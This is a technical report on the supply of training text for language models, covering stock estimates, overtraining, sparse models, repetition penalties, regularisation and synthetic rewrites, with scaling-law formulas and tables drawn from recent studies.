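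The date when the data runs out depends much less on the size of the stock than the stock's wide interval suggests. If data use grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock ten times as large lasts only 2.6 years longer. Uncertainty about demand matters more, because developers can choose to use far more or far less text than the formula gives.

Progress would not stop as soon as the stock ran out, either. Developers could keep training larger models on the same 300 trillion tokens, with diminishing returns. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve models as much as using up to 100 times more compute with unlimited text, but it would require 100 to 1,000 times more compute. They think it could sustain slowing progress for three to six years. These estimates are probably optimistic, because the scaling law they used leaves out the extra harm that scarce text does to large models.

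### Overtraining and sparse models

Researchers use the term overtraining for going above the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 11 times that ratio, and the 8-billion-parameter version at nearly 100 times the ratio.

If the ratio of training tokens to parameters is k times as high, a model trained with a given amount of compute needs √k times as many tokens, and the text runs out at 1/k of the compute.

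| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed at the Chinchilla ratio | Overtrained 5 times | Overtrained 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion | 41 trillion | 180 trillion |
| 10²⁷ | 58 trillion | 130 trillion | 580 trillion |
| 10²⁸ | 180 trillion | 410 trillion | 1,800 trillion |
| Run that uses 300 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

How much developers will overtrain depends on their customers. Villalobos and colleagues modelled a company that divides a fixed amount of compute between training and serving users, where demand rises with the model's quality and falls with its price. If customers care little about price, the most profitable model is close to the Chinchilla ratio. If they respond strongly to both price and quality, the most profitable model is overtrained by a factor of about 100. They tried several plausible strengths of response but did not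 measure any. The stock would run out in 2027 with fivefold overtraining and in 2025 with hundredfold overtraining.

The hundredfold case fits small models better than the largest ones, as the two versions of Llama 3 illustrate. Developers can also give up overtraining once text becomes scarce. Going back to 20 tokens per parameter saves a lot of text but requires a larger model that costs more to run.

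Sparse models complicate the calculation further because their compute depends only on the parameters they use on each token, and their total parameters can be ten or more times as many. In a mixture-of-experts model, the most common sparse design, the parameters form many groups, and only a few are active on each token. Researchers don't agree on whether the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter should count active or total parameters. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how to configure such models, counts active parameters, which leaves the square-root formula unchanged. If the ratio counts total parameters instead, a model with ten times as many total as active parameters needs about three times the text for the same compute, and the stock of text runs out at a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI mentions this tenfold effect in its study of scaling to 2030 but leaves it out of its estimates,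 saying that scaling laws for sparse models are poorly understood.

Developers of sparse models have used far more text than either version requires. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a model with 230 billion parameters, 9.8 billion of them active, trained on 29.2 trillion tokens, or about 3,000 tokens per active parameter and 127 per parameter overall. The training took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, and a dense model trained with that much compute at the Chinchilla ratio would have needed only 2.4 trillion tokens. Arcee AI's Trinity Large, with 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters active, trained on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), which is about eight times what the dense formula gives for the same compute.

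Part of this is overtraining, since both companies want models that are cheap to run, so we can't tell from these two cases how much text is needed because of sparsity itself. A commenter in *On AI Scaling*, a LessWrong discussion, guessed that the best sparse model at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 2,500 trillion tokens, perhaps 80 trillion distinct ones read 30 times over. The dense formula gives 400 trillion for the same compute. The commenter's figure is a rough estimate, but it is plausible that sparse models need more tokens. Sparsity is a form of algorithmic progress that reduces the compute needed to process each token without increasing the supply of tokens. A forecast that counts it as a gain in effective compute therefore brings forward both the date when the compute is affordable and the date when the text runs out.

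### Images, video and private text

Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030 converted non-text data to an equivalent number of text tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues did the same for private text. The amounts in the table are not adjusted for quality or repetition.

| Kind of data | Amount | Text-equivalent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web | 250 billion pages | 510 trillion |
| Images | 10 trillion | 220 trillion |
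| Video | 10 trillion seconds | 220 trillion |
| Audio that does not duplicate text or video | 0.5 to 1 trillion seconds | 50 to 100 trillion |
| Closed social platforms | | about 760 trillion |
| Instant messages | 100 billion a day | over 1,000 trillion |
| Email | 300 billion a day | about 625 trillion a year |

Converting images and video to tokens is the weakest step. Epoch AI uses 22 tokens for an image and for each second of video. It started from a compact encoder that represents an image with 32 tokens, then lowered the number because the encoder chooses each token from a smaller dictionary than a language model does. Other encoders use 1,024 tokens per image, and Epoch AI's own range is 2 to 290. Villalobos and colleagues had chosen 30, roughly halfway (on a logarithmic scale) between an estimate that an image carries at least three tokens' worth of information and encoders that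 use hundreds.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's video amounts to 1,350 trillion tokens, assuming that YouTube holds 7% of it because YouTube has 7% of internet traffic. Epoch AI's later study estimated 220 trillion, assuming that YouTube holds most of the world's video. The earlier figure seems to contain an arithmetic error. The paper gives 100 trillion tokens for YouTube, but a trillion seconds of uploads a year for ten years, at 30 tokens a second, comes to 300 trillion. If most of what a language model could learn from a video is in the speech, all these figures are too high, because people speak at no more than about five tokens a second. At that rate, ten trillion seconds of continuous speech would come to at most 50 trillion tokens.

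Epoch AI estimates that 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens of text, images, video and audio will be available by 2030, after allowing for data quality, repeated training passes and growth in the stock. That would be enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The top of the range requires high values for every input at once: twice as many images and seconds of video as the central estimate, 100 tokens per image or second of video, a stock that doubles by 2030, and ten training passes over the fifth of the data left after filtering.

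A token count of this kind measures how much space an image takes up, which is a poor guide to how much a model learns from it. If pictures and video are to replace missing text, training on them has to make the model better at language, reasoning or whatever else is being forecast. There is some evidence that it can. Epoch AI cites work in which training on speech and text together beat training on either alone, and Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues found some synergy between text and other kinds of data in an even mix. But research on such transfer is scarce, and Epoch AI says it cannot conclude that multimodal data will help. The datasets behind the multimodal models it looked at were 10% to 40% images, which developers included mainly so that the models could understand images. A forecast of a system that works with cameras or robots can count video data almost in full, but for a system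 that does research in writing, it is safer to assume that video adds little.

Developers can also record more video. Manufacturers produced about 7 billion image sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded for a year, they would capture 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds of video, 20,000 times the present stock. Astronomy and genomics produce even more data, but most of it is noise or repetition. For instance, at most 0.4% of the human genome varies between people, and Epoch AI thinks the world's genetic and protein sequences would come to tens of trillions of tokens without duplicates.

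Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on closed platforms by counting posts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit and dividing each total by the platform's share of web traffic. The four estimates range from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens, so their average of 760 trillion is accurate only to within a factor of ten. Adding this text and private messages to the indexed web would raise the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens and delay the shortage by about a year and a half.

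They doubt that developers could use most of it. Training on private messages would gravely violate users' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. Social media posts are worse training material than web pages, and the platforms belong to competitors who are unlikely to pool them. Hiring writers would not make up the difference, since ten million people typing full time would produce only about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

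Epoch AI thought in 2024 that copyright was unlikely to greatly reduce the total amount of public text, since individual authors rarely have the means to sue and large publishers often agree to sell licences. By then OpenAI had signed licensing agreements with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media. Restrictions would affect books and reputable news most, so developers could lose some of the best text even if the token count barely changed.

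### Where usage stands in 2026

The period in which Villalobos and colleagues forecast that the stock of 300 trillion tokens would run out has begun, but the datasets that developers disclose are still far smaller. MiniMax's 29.2 trillion tokens, among the largest figures on record, is about a tenth of the stock. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the Korean model Motif 3 trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them from the Nemotron datasets that Nvidia assembled. SK Telecom's A.X K2 used 8.2 trillion, including text written by other models, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Even SmolLM3, a much smaller model with 3 billion parameters, trained on about 11 trillion tokens before its final tuning, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

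These figures count tokens processed, which can include repeated and synthetic text, so the amount of distinct human text may be much lower. They are also below the historical trend, since growth of 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would have led to about 86 trillion in 2026. If the largest disclosed dataset grew at that rate from MiniMax's 29.2 trillion, it would reach 300 trillion in early 2029, or in late 2029 if it only doubled each year.

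The companies with the most compute do not publish the size of their datasets, so disclosed figures may be a poor guide to the largest runs. A rough estimate has to be based on compute. Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. If the largest pretraining runs have grown fourfold a year since then, they now take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and need about 46 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, around 15% of the effective stock. At MiniMax's ratio of tokens to active parameters, the same compute would require more than 500 trillion. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the leading developers have ample data or are already training on all of it more than once.

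The supply of new human text has become harder to measure because AI is writing or editing more of the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran two AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl archives between 2019 and 2026 and corrected for the detectors' errors. About 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and the share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. It ranged from 11.6% on the most widely linked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, to 27.5% on the least linked ones, mostly small businesses and personal pages.

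Epoch AI expected the stock of public text to grow by about 7% a year. If the number of pages grows at that rate while the AI share rises by eight points, the number of pages without any AI text falls by about 3% a year. The stock isn't shrinking, because the older archives remain and a page edited with an AI tool may still contain plenty that is new. But forecasters should not count on fresh human writing to push the date back by much. Even at 7% a year, the stock would take ten years to double, while developers' need for tokens doubles every year at current rates of compute growth.

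## How much extra compute does it take to train on the same text again?

According to scaling laws fitted to small language models, a developer who needs eight times as much text as exists can train on the existing text repeatedly and use only about 30% more compute than if it had enough new text. But a fixed stock of text limits how far the loss can fall, no matter how much compute the developer uses. Better training methods let the loss fall further, but nobody knows where the limit lies for commercial datasets, which contain trillions of tokens.

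### What a repeated token is worth

Until 2023, most developers of large language models trained on each token once, and some researchers advised against repeating text at all. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of repetition by training more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on a collection of web pages called C4. They measured each model's loss on text held out from training. In some runs they fixed the number of distinct tokens and varied the model size and the number of training passes, and in others they fixed the compute and varied how many of the tokens were new rather than repeated.

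Training on the same text a few times did almost no harm. With the same compute, a model of 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens. Smaller models showed no significant drop in performance on 19 language tasks at up to about four passes.

They summarised the results in a formula for effective data, D′, which is the number of new tokens that would have taught the model as much as the repeated ones did:

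D′ = U + R*·U·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repetitions, or passes minus one. R* is a constant that sets how fast repetition loses its value. The idea is that a model learns part of what a text contains on each pass, so there is less left to learn on the next. With R* at its fitted value of 15.4, each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before.

For four passes, R is 3 and 1 − e^(−3/15.4) is 0.177. The three repetitions are worth 15.4 × 0.177 = 2.7 times the distinct text, and the first pass brings the total to 3.7. The last column of the table divides the number of passes by the effective data. This gives m, the compute penalty for a model that stays the same size, because four passes take the compute of four units of text and give the benefit of 3.7.

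| Training passes | Effective data, in multiples of U | Compute penalty m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | infinite |

By this formula, a developer with 1 trillion distinct tokens can never do better than someone who makes one pass over 16.4 trillion.

The ceiling of 16 is a rough estimate. The formula applies a similar decay to parameters beyond the number that suits the distinct text. When Muennighoff and colleagues left that part out, R* fell to 2.9 and the ceiling to about 4. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, refitted R* and got 7.8 on their own models and 23.8 on the 2023 runs, which puts the ceiling at about 9 or 25. The range of 3 to 15 that Villalobos and colleagues started from in estimating the stock of text is therefore reasonable, if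 a little narrow.

Reaching the lowest possible loss on a small dataset takes a lot of compute. With 100 million distinct tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues reached the lowest loss by using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes as would be best for a single reading, which took about 7,000 times as much compute. That factor is not m, because reaching the same loss with unlimited text would also have taken much more compute than the single reading did. They also found that Python code could replace up to half of the text without lowering scores on language tasks. They suggest doubling a dataset with code and then making four passes, which gives eight times as many training tokens as the original dataset.

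The formula allows effective data to level off as passes are added but never to fall, so it can't account for the runs in which the loss went up. Models that made 44 passes got worse partway through training. Muennighoff and colleagues removed most runs of this kind before fitting, because they thought poor training settings were to blame and better ones would make the loss level off instead.

### When more passes make a model worse

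A model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it. Its predictions keep improving on the training text but get worse on new text, which is called overfitting. Larger models overfit more easily because they can memorise more.

Lovelace and colleagues built this harm into a scaling law. They trained hundreds of models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, for up to 16 passes. First they fitted the Chinchilla law to the runs with a single pass. Then they used it to predict the other runs as if every token were new, and counted the amount by which the loss exceeded the prediction as the cost of repetition. The simplest version of their law is

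L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

The third term counts a repeated token the same as a new one. The last term is the overfitting penalty, which grows with the number of repetitions and the number of parameters per distinct token. With P estimated at 0.023, the penalty is about 0.035 per repetition for a model with 300 million parameters and 200 million distinct tokens. In a more flexible version with four fitted constants, doubling the repetitions multiplies the penalty by about 3.2, and doubling the model size multiplies it by about 2.5.

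The simple version explains 95% of the variance in loss among their runs with repetition, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula. It also fits the 2023 runs better than the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues designed for them.

Past a certain amount of compute, extra passes over the same text don't help or make the model worse. In one test, Lovelace and colleagues used 500 million distinct tokens and trained the model that each scaling law recommended. Under the Chinchilla law, which treats repeated tokens as new, this meant eight passes at 10¹⁹ FLOP and ten passes with a larger model at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the loss rose from 2.94 to 3.02. At the higher budget, the 2023 formula led to seven passes and a loss of 2.96. The new law led to a model with 2.2 billion parameters, only three passes, and a loss of 2.88.

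This contradicts the advice of Muennighoff and colleagues, who had recommended smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants that the 2023 paper used for the Chinchilla law. These came from other researchers' runs and explained only 71% of the variance in the paper's own single-pass results. Refitted constants explained 99%, and with them the 2023 data also favoured larger models and fewer passes. The decay of surplus parameters practically disappeared as well, so it had probably been making up for the poor fit.

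Roberts and colleagues saw the same harm from repeated text at a somewhat larger scale in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. Their 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 5 billion distinct tokens, got worse after three passes over them.

### Regularisation

Regularisation is any change to training that discourages a model from memorising. The most common kind is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if training keeps enlarging it, so patterns that recur throughout the data are retained better than the details of a single document. Developers usually set the strength of weight decay to 0.1, a value that goes back to GPT-3.

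Raising it to 1.0 cut the overfitting constant P by about 70% in Lovelace and colleagues' experiments. They then trained models on 250 million distinct tokens at three levels of compute, using their law to choose the model size and number of passes for each. The table gives the loss, converted from the perplexities they report.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
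| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| 5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.13 | 3.08 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.14 | 3.01 |

The loss had stopped falling by 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with standard weight decay, but was still falling at 10¹⁹ FLOP with strong weight decay.

However, strong weight decay raises E, the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters, from 1.84 to 2.05, so a developer with plenty of new text is better off with the standard setting. The best strength depends on both compute and the amount of text. With 100 million tokens, a weight decay of 1.0 becomes the best of the four settings tested at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and with 400 million at about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

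In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues fixed the data at 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the lowest loss that any amount of compute could reach. With standard settings, more passes over the text eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then retuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes for each model size, and the loss fell steadily as the models grew. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. By extrapolating the trend in loss, they estimated that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43.

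They got lower still with ensembling, which means training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Each model learns somewhat different things, depending on its random starting point and the order of the training text. Kim and colleagues expressed the gains as data efficiency, meaning how much more text the standard method would need to match the result.

| Method, with 200 million distinct tokens | Lowest loss | Data efficiency, extrapolated to unlimited compute | Data efficiency, best trained model |
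|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Retuned, with strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Retuned, with ensembling | 3.17 | 5.2 | 3.75 |

The best ensemble had five members with 1.4 billion parameters each. Under Kim and colleagues' usual settings, each member made twice as many passes over the text as a single model, so the ensemble took roughly ten times as much compute to train but was less than twice as data-efficient. An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, but the researchers could transfer most of its advantage to one small model by training that model on the ensemble's output along with the original text.

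If a fivefold gain in data efficiency held for commercial models, it would delay the date when text runs out by less than two years at the historical growth rate of data use.

Kim and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, further on mathematical web pages. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. This comparison overstates what they gained from the smaller dataset, because the model trained on all 73 billion tokens used the original training settings. Reducing the batch size, the amount of text processed before each adjustment to the model, had alone raised the score with the smaller dataset from 30.6% to 34.5%. Strong weight decay did not help in this test.

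Xu and colleagues looked for a method that would improve on strong weight decay alone. Their models train on both the normal text and a copy with random tokens blanked out, so they cannot rely on memorising the exact wording. This lowered the loss at every model size they tried, with the largest gains in the two largest models. At 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million tokens, the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. Xu and colleagues estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, but it roughly doubles the compute per training step. The gains on other tests are harder to interpret. The biggest was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing gives 50%.

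### The lowest loss that a fixed amount of text allows

With all these methods, the loss can't fall below some minimum, and a short calculation shows why. It adds the simplest repetition term, P·(D/U − 1), which Roberts and colleagues use for training without rewritten text, to the Chinchilla law. D is the number of tokens processed, so D/U is the number of passes. P is now the loss that each extra pass adds, whatever the size of the model.

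L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P·(D/U − 1)

1. Let the model grow without limit, so that A/N^α shrinks to zero.
2. Choose D. More passes lower B/D^β and raise the repetition term, and the two effects balance when βB/D^(β+1) = P/U. The best value is therefore D* = (βBU/P)^(1/(1+β)).
3. Put D* back into the law. The lowest possible loss is E + (1 + β)·B/D*^β − P.

If D* is smaller than U, a single pass is best and the floor is E + B/U^β. Either way, the floor is above E for any finite amount of text. A target loss above the floor has a finite compute penalty, but no amount of compute can reach a target below it. More text lowers the floor, and so does a smaller P, unless the method that reduces P raises E enough to offset the gain.

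This version overstates how well very large models perform, because the overfitting penalty grows with model size. Under Lovelace and colleagues' law, a developer has to choose the model size and the number of passes together. The next table uses their more flexible version, with the constants they fitted at standard weight decay, for 200 million distinct tokens. For each target, it compares the least compute needed with this text to the least needed with unlimited text.

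| Target loss | Tokens an unlimited-text run would use | Share of these available | Best number of passes | Compute penalty m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.40 | 1.2 billion | 16% | 6 | 1.1 |
| 3.30 | 1.5 billion | 14% | 7 | 1.2 |
| 3.25 | 1.6 billion | 13% | 7 | 1.3 |
| 3.205 (the floor) | 1.7 billion | 12% | 7 | 2.0 |
| 3.20 or lower | more than 1.7 billion | less than 12% | none is enough | infinite |

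The compute penalty stays small until the amount of text is almost down to the floor. When each token could be used only once, a developer with 15% of the optimal text needed about 950 times as much compute. With repetition, a developer with 13% needs 1.3 times as much. While compute grows fourfold a year, a penalty of 1.3 delays a forecast by about ten weeks and a penalty of 2 delays it by six months. Just below the floor, waiting for more compute doesn't help unless the developer also finds more text or a better training method.

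With repeated text, a model with about 320 million parameters reaches the floor, and larger or smaller models do worse. Strong weight decay lowers the floor to about 3.12, about as low as 25% more text would bring it at the standard setting.

With more text, the law gives odd results at extreme model sizes. It has no overfitting penalty for a single pass, so its lowest predicted loss can come from training an enormous model on the text once. With 400 million tokens, that model would need about 300 billion parameters to beat repeated training, far more than any model Lovelace and colleagues tested. Even then, the predicted loss could not fall below E + B/U^β.

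### From millions of tokens to trillions

The other experiments, like Xu and colleagues', are far smaller than commercial training runs. Kim and colleagues used models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and up to 1.6 billion distinct tokens. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their law to models of up to 1 billion parameters and checked it on models of up to 5 billion.

The two versions of Lovelace and colleagues' law both fit the small runs well but differ widely at larger scale. For a model with 10 trillion parameters trained for four passes over 100 trillion distinct tokens, roughly the scale at which public text would run short, the simple version gives an overfitting penalty of 0.007. The flexible version gives 0.7, which would ruin the model.

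The largest direct comparison fits the simple version better than the flexible one. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for four passes, and it ended about 0.01 above the run on new text. For a model of that size, the simple version predicts 0.014 and the flexible one 0.038, although the two groups used different text and training settings. Galactica, a model with 120 billion parameters, also kept improving on held-out text through 4.25 passes, but its developers did not train a comparison model on new text. A penalty close to 1 for the first few passes is therefore the best estimate for large models too, though there is little evidence for it.

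The floor is much less certain. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the lowest loss falls with the amount of text at about the same rate for all three methods. If this holds for larger datasets, the gains in data efficiency would be just as large for commercial ones. Lovelace and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, because strong weight decay raises E, which matters more as the other errors shrink.

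Extending Kim and colleagues' fitted curve to 100 trillion tokens gives a loss floor of about 2.0. Extending the curve that Xu and colleagues fitted to their strongly regularised models, 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125 with U in billions of tokens, gives about 0.8. Both groups trained on DCLM, a collection of web text. The 0.8 figure is hard to believe because the refitted Chinchilla law estimates that the unpredictable part of web text alone contributes a loss of about 1.8, and Xu and colleagues' curve drops below that at only 26 billion tokens.

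## Can AI-written text replace missing human text?

AI-written text can replace some of the missing human text, and producing it takes little extra compute. In the test closest to a real shortage, models trained partly on reworded copies of a fixed body of text reached a loss about 5% below the lowest that repeating the text alone allowed. Having roughly two and a half times as much text would give the same gain. But there is still a limit to how low the loss can go, and rewording can't add facts that the original text lacks.

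### Kinds of synthetic text

In free generation, a developer prompts a large model to write something new from what it learned in training. Generated textbooks are a common example. Cosmopedia, an open dataset, contains about 27 billion tokens of textbooks, blog posts and stories that the model Mixtral wrote on topics taken from web pages. According to *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data-curation company DatologyAI, such datasets stay small because prompting a large model is slow and expensive.

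To make a synthetic rewrite, a model rewords a real document as, for example, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. The facts come from the document, so the rewriter can be a small model that takes little compute. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC collection includes 1.5 trillion tokens of rewrites made from good web pages.

A model can combine the two methods by writing exercises based on a real document. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a system that turns ordinary pretraining documents into mathematical training data. In the paper's tests with a 123-billion-parameter generator, the benefit to models of 1 to 8 billion parameters levelled off at about 300 billion synthetic tokens.

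Mixing synthetic and human text works better than using synthetic text alone. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Feiyang Kang and colleagues at Meta trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures. Training only on AI rewrites was no faster than training on web text, and training only on generated textbooks gave a notably higher loss on many kinds of text. A mixture of one third rewrites and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone when the dataset was large. Kang and colleagues did not count the compute used to generate the synthetic text, which a forecast has to include.

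### The compute cost of rewriting

Nicholas Roberts, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues included that cost in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. Their formula for the total compute is

C = 6ND + 4·N_r·R·D

The first term is the usual training compute. R is the share of the D training tokens that are rewrites, and N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter. The rewriter uses about two operations per parameter for each token it reads and two for each token it writes, or about four per token written if the rewrite is as long as the original.

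Dividing the second term by the first gives a surcharge of (2/3) × (N_r/N) × R.

| Share of rewrites, R | Extra compute, rewriter as large as the new model | Extra compute, rewriter a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 32% | 21% | 2% |
| 71% | 47% | 5% |
| 100% | 67% | 7% |

If compute grows fourfold a year, needing 21% more of it delays a forecast by about seven weeks, and needing 67% more delays it by a little over four months. These figures exclude the compute used to train the rewriting model. They also assume that the developer uses each rewrite for only one model, so they are too high for a company that trains several models on the same dataset.

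In practice, the extra compute may be much smaller. Maini and colleagues trained models on text rewritten by Llama models of three sizes. The trained models' average accuracy on 14 tests was 47.3% with a 1-billion-parameter rewriter, 48.8% with 3 billion parameters and 49.2% with 8 billion, so increasing the rewriter's size had nearly stopped helping. Rewriting 100 trillion tokens once with a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 0.2% of the 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest pretraining runs may now use.

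### Rewriting when human text is plentiful

Roberts and colleagues predict the loss from the model size, the number of tokens and the share of rewrites:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F

The first two terms are the size error and training error of the Chinchilla law. F is the cost of repeating natural text, which shrinks as rewrites take the place of repeated passes. E, the irreducible loss, now depends on R:

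E(R) = E₀ − λₙ·ln(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ·ln(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

The analysis divides the test text into a part that resembles the natural training text (with weight λₙ) and a part that resembles the rewrites (with weight λₛ). The constants ρₙ and ρₛ measure how well each kind of training text covers the other's part. As rewrites replace natural text in the mixture, the λₙ term grows and the λₛ term shrinks. The best share of rewrites is where these two effects balance.

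In their first set of experiments, they had more natural text than they could use. That text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the rewrites came from SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. They fitted the law to small runs and used it to predict the best share for a run of 10²² FLOP, which was 32%. Then they used that much compute to train each of four models with 22 billion parameters on 76 billion tokens.

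The table gives their results in bits per byte, which is the loss converted to bits and divided by the text's length in bytes. The general-text column is an average over Paloma, a test collection of 16 kinds of text, including Wikipedia and Twitter.

| Share of rewrites | General text | Mathematics | Code | Accuracy on knowledge and reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.061 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 61.9% |
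| 32% | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 62.2% |
| 50% | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 62.0% |
| 100% | 1.052 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 59.4% |
| SmolLM2, the rewriter | 0.972 | 0.697 | 0.426 | 60.6% |

The predicted share gave the lowest loss on general text, and the law had forecast all four losses to within 1.4%.

The best share of rewritten text rises with compute, from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²², because rewriting takes less compute relative to training as models grow. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best model has about 0.55 billion parameters, and rewriting a token with SmolLM2 takes twice as much compute as training on it. For the 22-billion-parameter model, rewriting takes a twentieth as much compute as training. If rewriting took no compute, the best share would be about 33% at every scale. The law's constants also imply that a 10% share gives more than nine tenths of the possible gain. A gain from volume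 alone would keep growing with the share, so rewrites seem to help here by adding a kind of text that the corpus lacks.

The model trained with 32% rewrites had a lower loss than SmolLM2 on 10 of the 16 kinds of text, with only a tenth of the training compute. So a rewriter's ability does not set a ceiling for models trained on its output. But the model trained only on natural text beat SmolLM2 on six of the 16, and rewrites added four more by loss margins of less than 0.01. The model with rewrites beat SmolLM2 on only three when compared with its base version, which lacks the later training to follow instructions.

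This result is weak evidence about what would happen if human text ran out, because the new model learned indirectly, through the rewriter, from trillions of tokens of human text that it never read. The rewriter, SmolLM2, had trained on 11 trillion tokens, about 145 times as many as the new model processed. Its training data included large collections of code and mathematics that FineWeb-Edu mostly lacks, and computer code alone accounted for a third of the improvement on general text.

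The gain also depends on how good the natural text is. Roberts and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with DCLM, a stronger collection of web pages, and the best share fell to about 8%. The fitted floor dropped by 0.006 bits per byte, compared with 0.082 on FineWeb-Edu. Leading developers probably filter their text at least as carefully, so their gain should be closer to the smaller figure while they still have new text.

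### Rewriting when human text is scarce

Developers of the largest models can't gain knowledge from a stronger model's rewrites, because no stronger model exists. Roberts and colleagues simulated this situation in a second set of experiments, with 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu as the only natural text.

1. They trained a rewriter of the same size as the planned model on the 5 billion tokens, in a single pass.
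2. They taught it to follow rewriting instructions with 7 million tokens of examples from GLM-5.2, a much stronger model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.
3. The rewriter then reworded the 5 billion tokens again and again, with random variation, as tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations and lists of questions.
4. They trained the new model on mixtures of the original text and the rewrites. They expressed each compute budget as the number of passes over the original text that it would pay for, from 3 to 24, with the cost of rewriting included.

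The best mixture of natural text and rewrites beat natural text alone at every model size tested, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model and budget, the best mixture was 71% rewrites. That budget covered 81 billion training tokens, or fewer than five passes over the original text plus about 12 rewrites of each document.

The best mixture lowers the 3-billion-parameter model's loss by about 5% compared with a run on natural text planned for about four passes. The mixture reached about 1.165 bits per byte, and the constants that Roberts and colleagues fitted for this model size imply that the natural-text run would reach about 1.23. The loss of 1.512 after 24 passes over the original text would be an unfair baseline, because the model had overfitted and a developer would have stopped training earlier. The best saved copy from that run had reached 1.241.

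The same constants imply that the mixture's loss, with the best share of rewrites, reaches a minimum of about 1.16 at a budget of roughly 25 passes, near the largest budget tested. Beyond that, a model of this size can't benefit from more compute without new text or a better method.

By the fitted law, repetition alone gives the same loss as a single reading of about 10 billion distinct tokens, and rewriting raises the equivalent to roughly 25 billion tokens. At the historical growth rate of data use, this 2.5-fold gain postpones the shortage by about a year. The estimate is rough because Roberts and colleagues trained no model on more than 5 billion distinct tokens in this setting, and the law's typical error of 0.015 bits per byte could put the 25 billion figure anywhere between 20 and 36 billion.

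The compute budgets exclude training the rewriter. That training took one pass over the text, so counting it would add about 4% to a budget of 24 passes and a third to a budget of three. The GLM-5.2 examples also brought in a small amount of outside knowledge. They had only 0.14% as many tokens as the original text, but they were enough to teach the rewriter a style that the web pages did not have.

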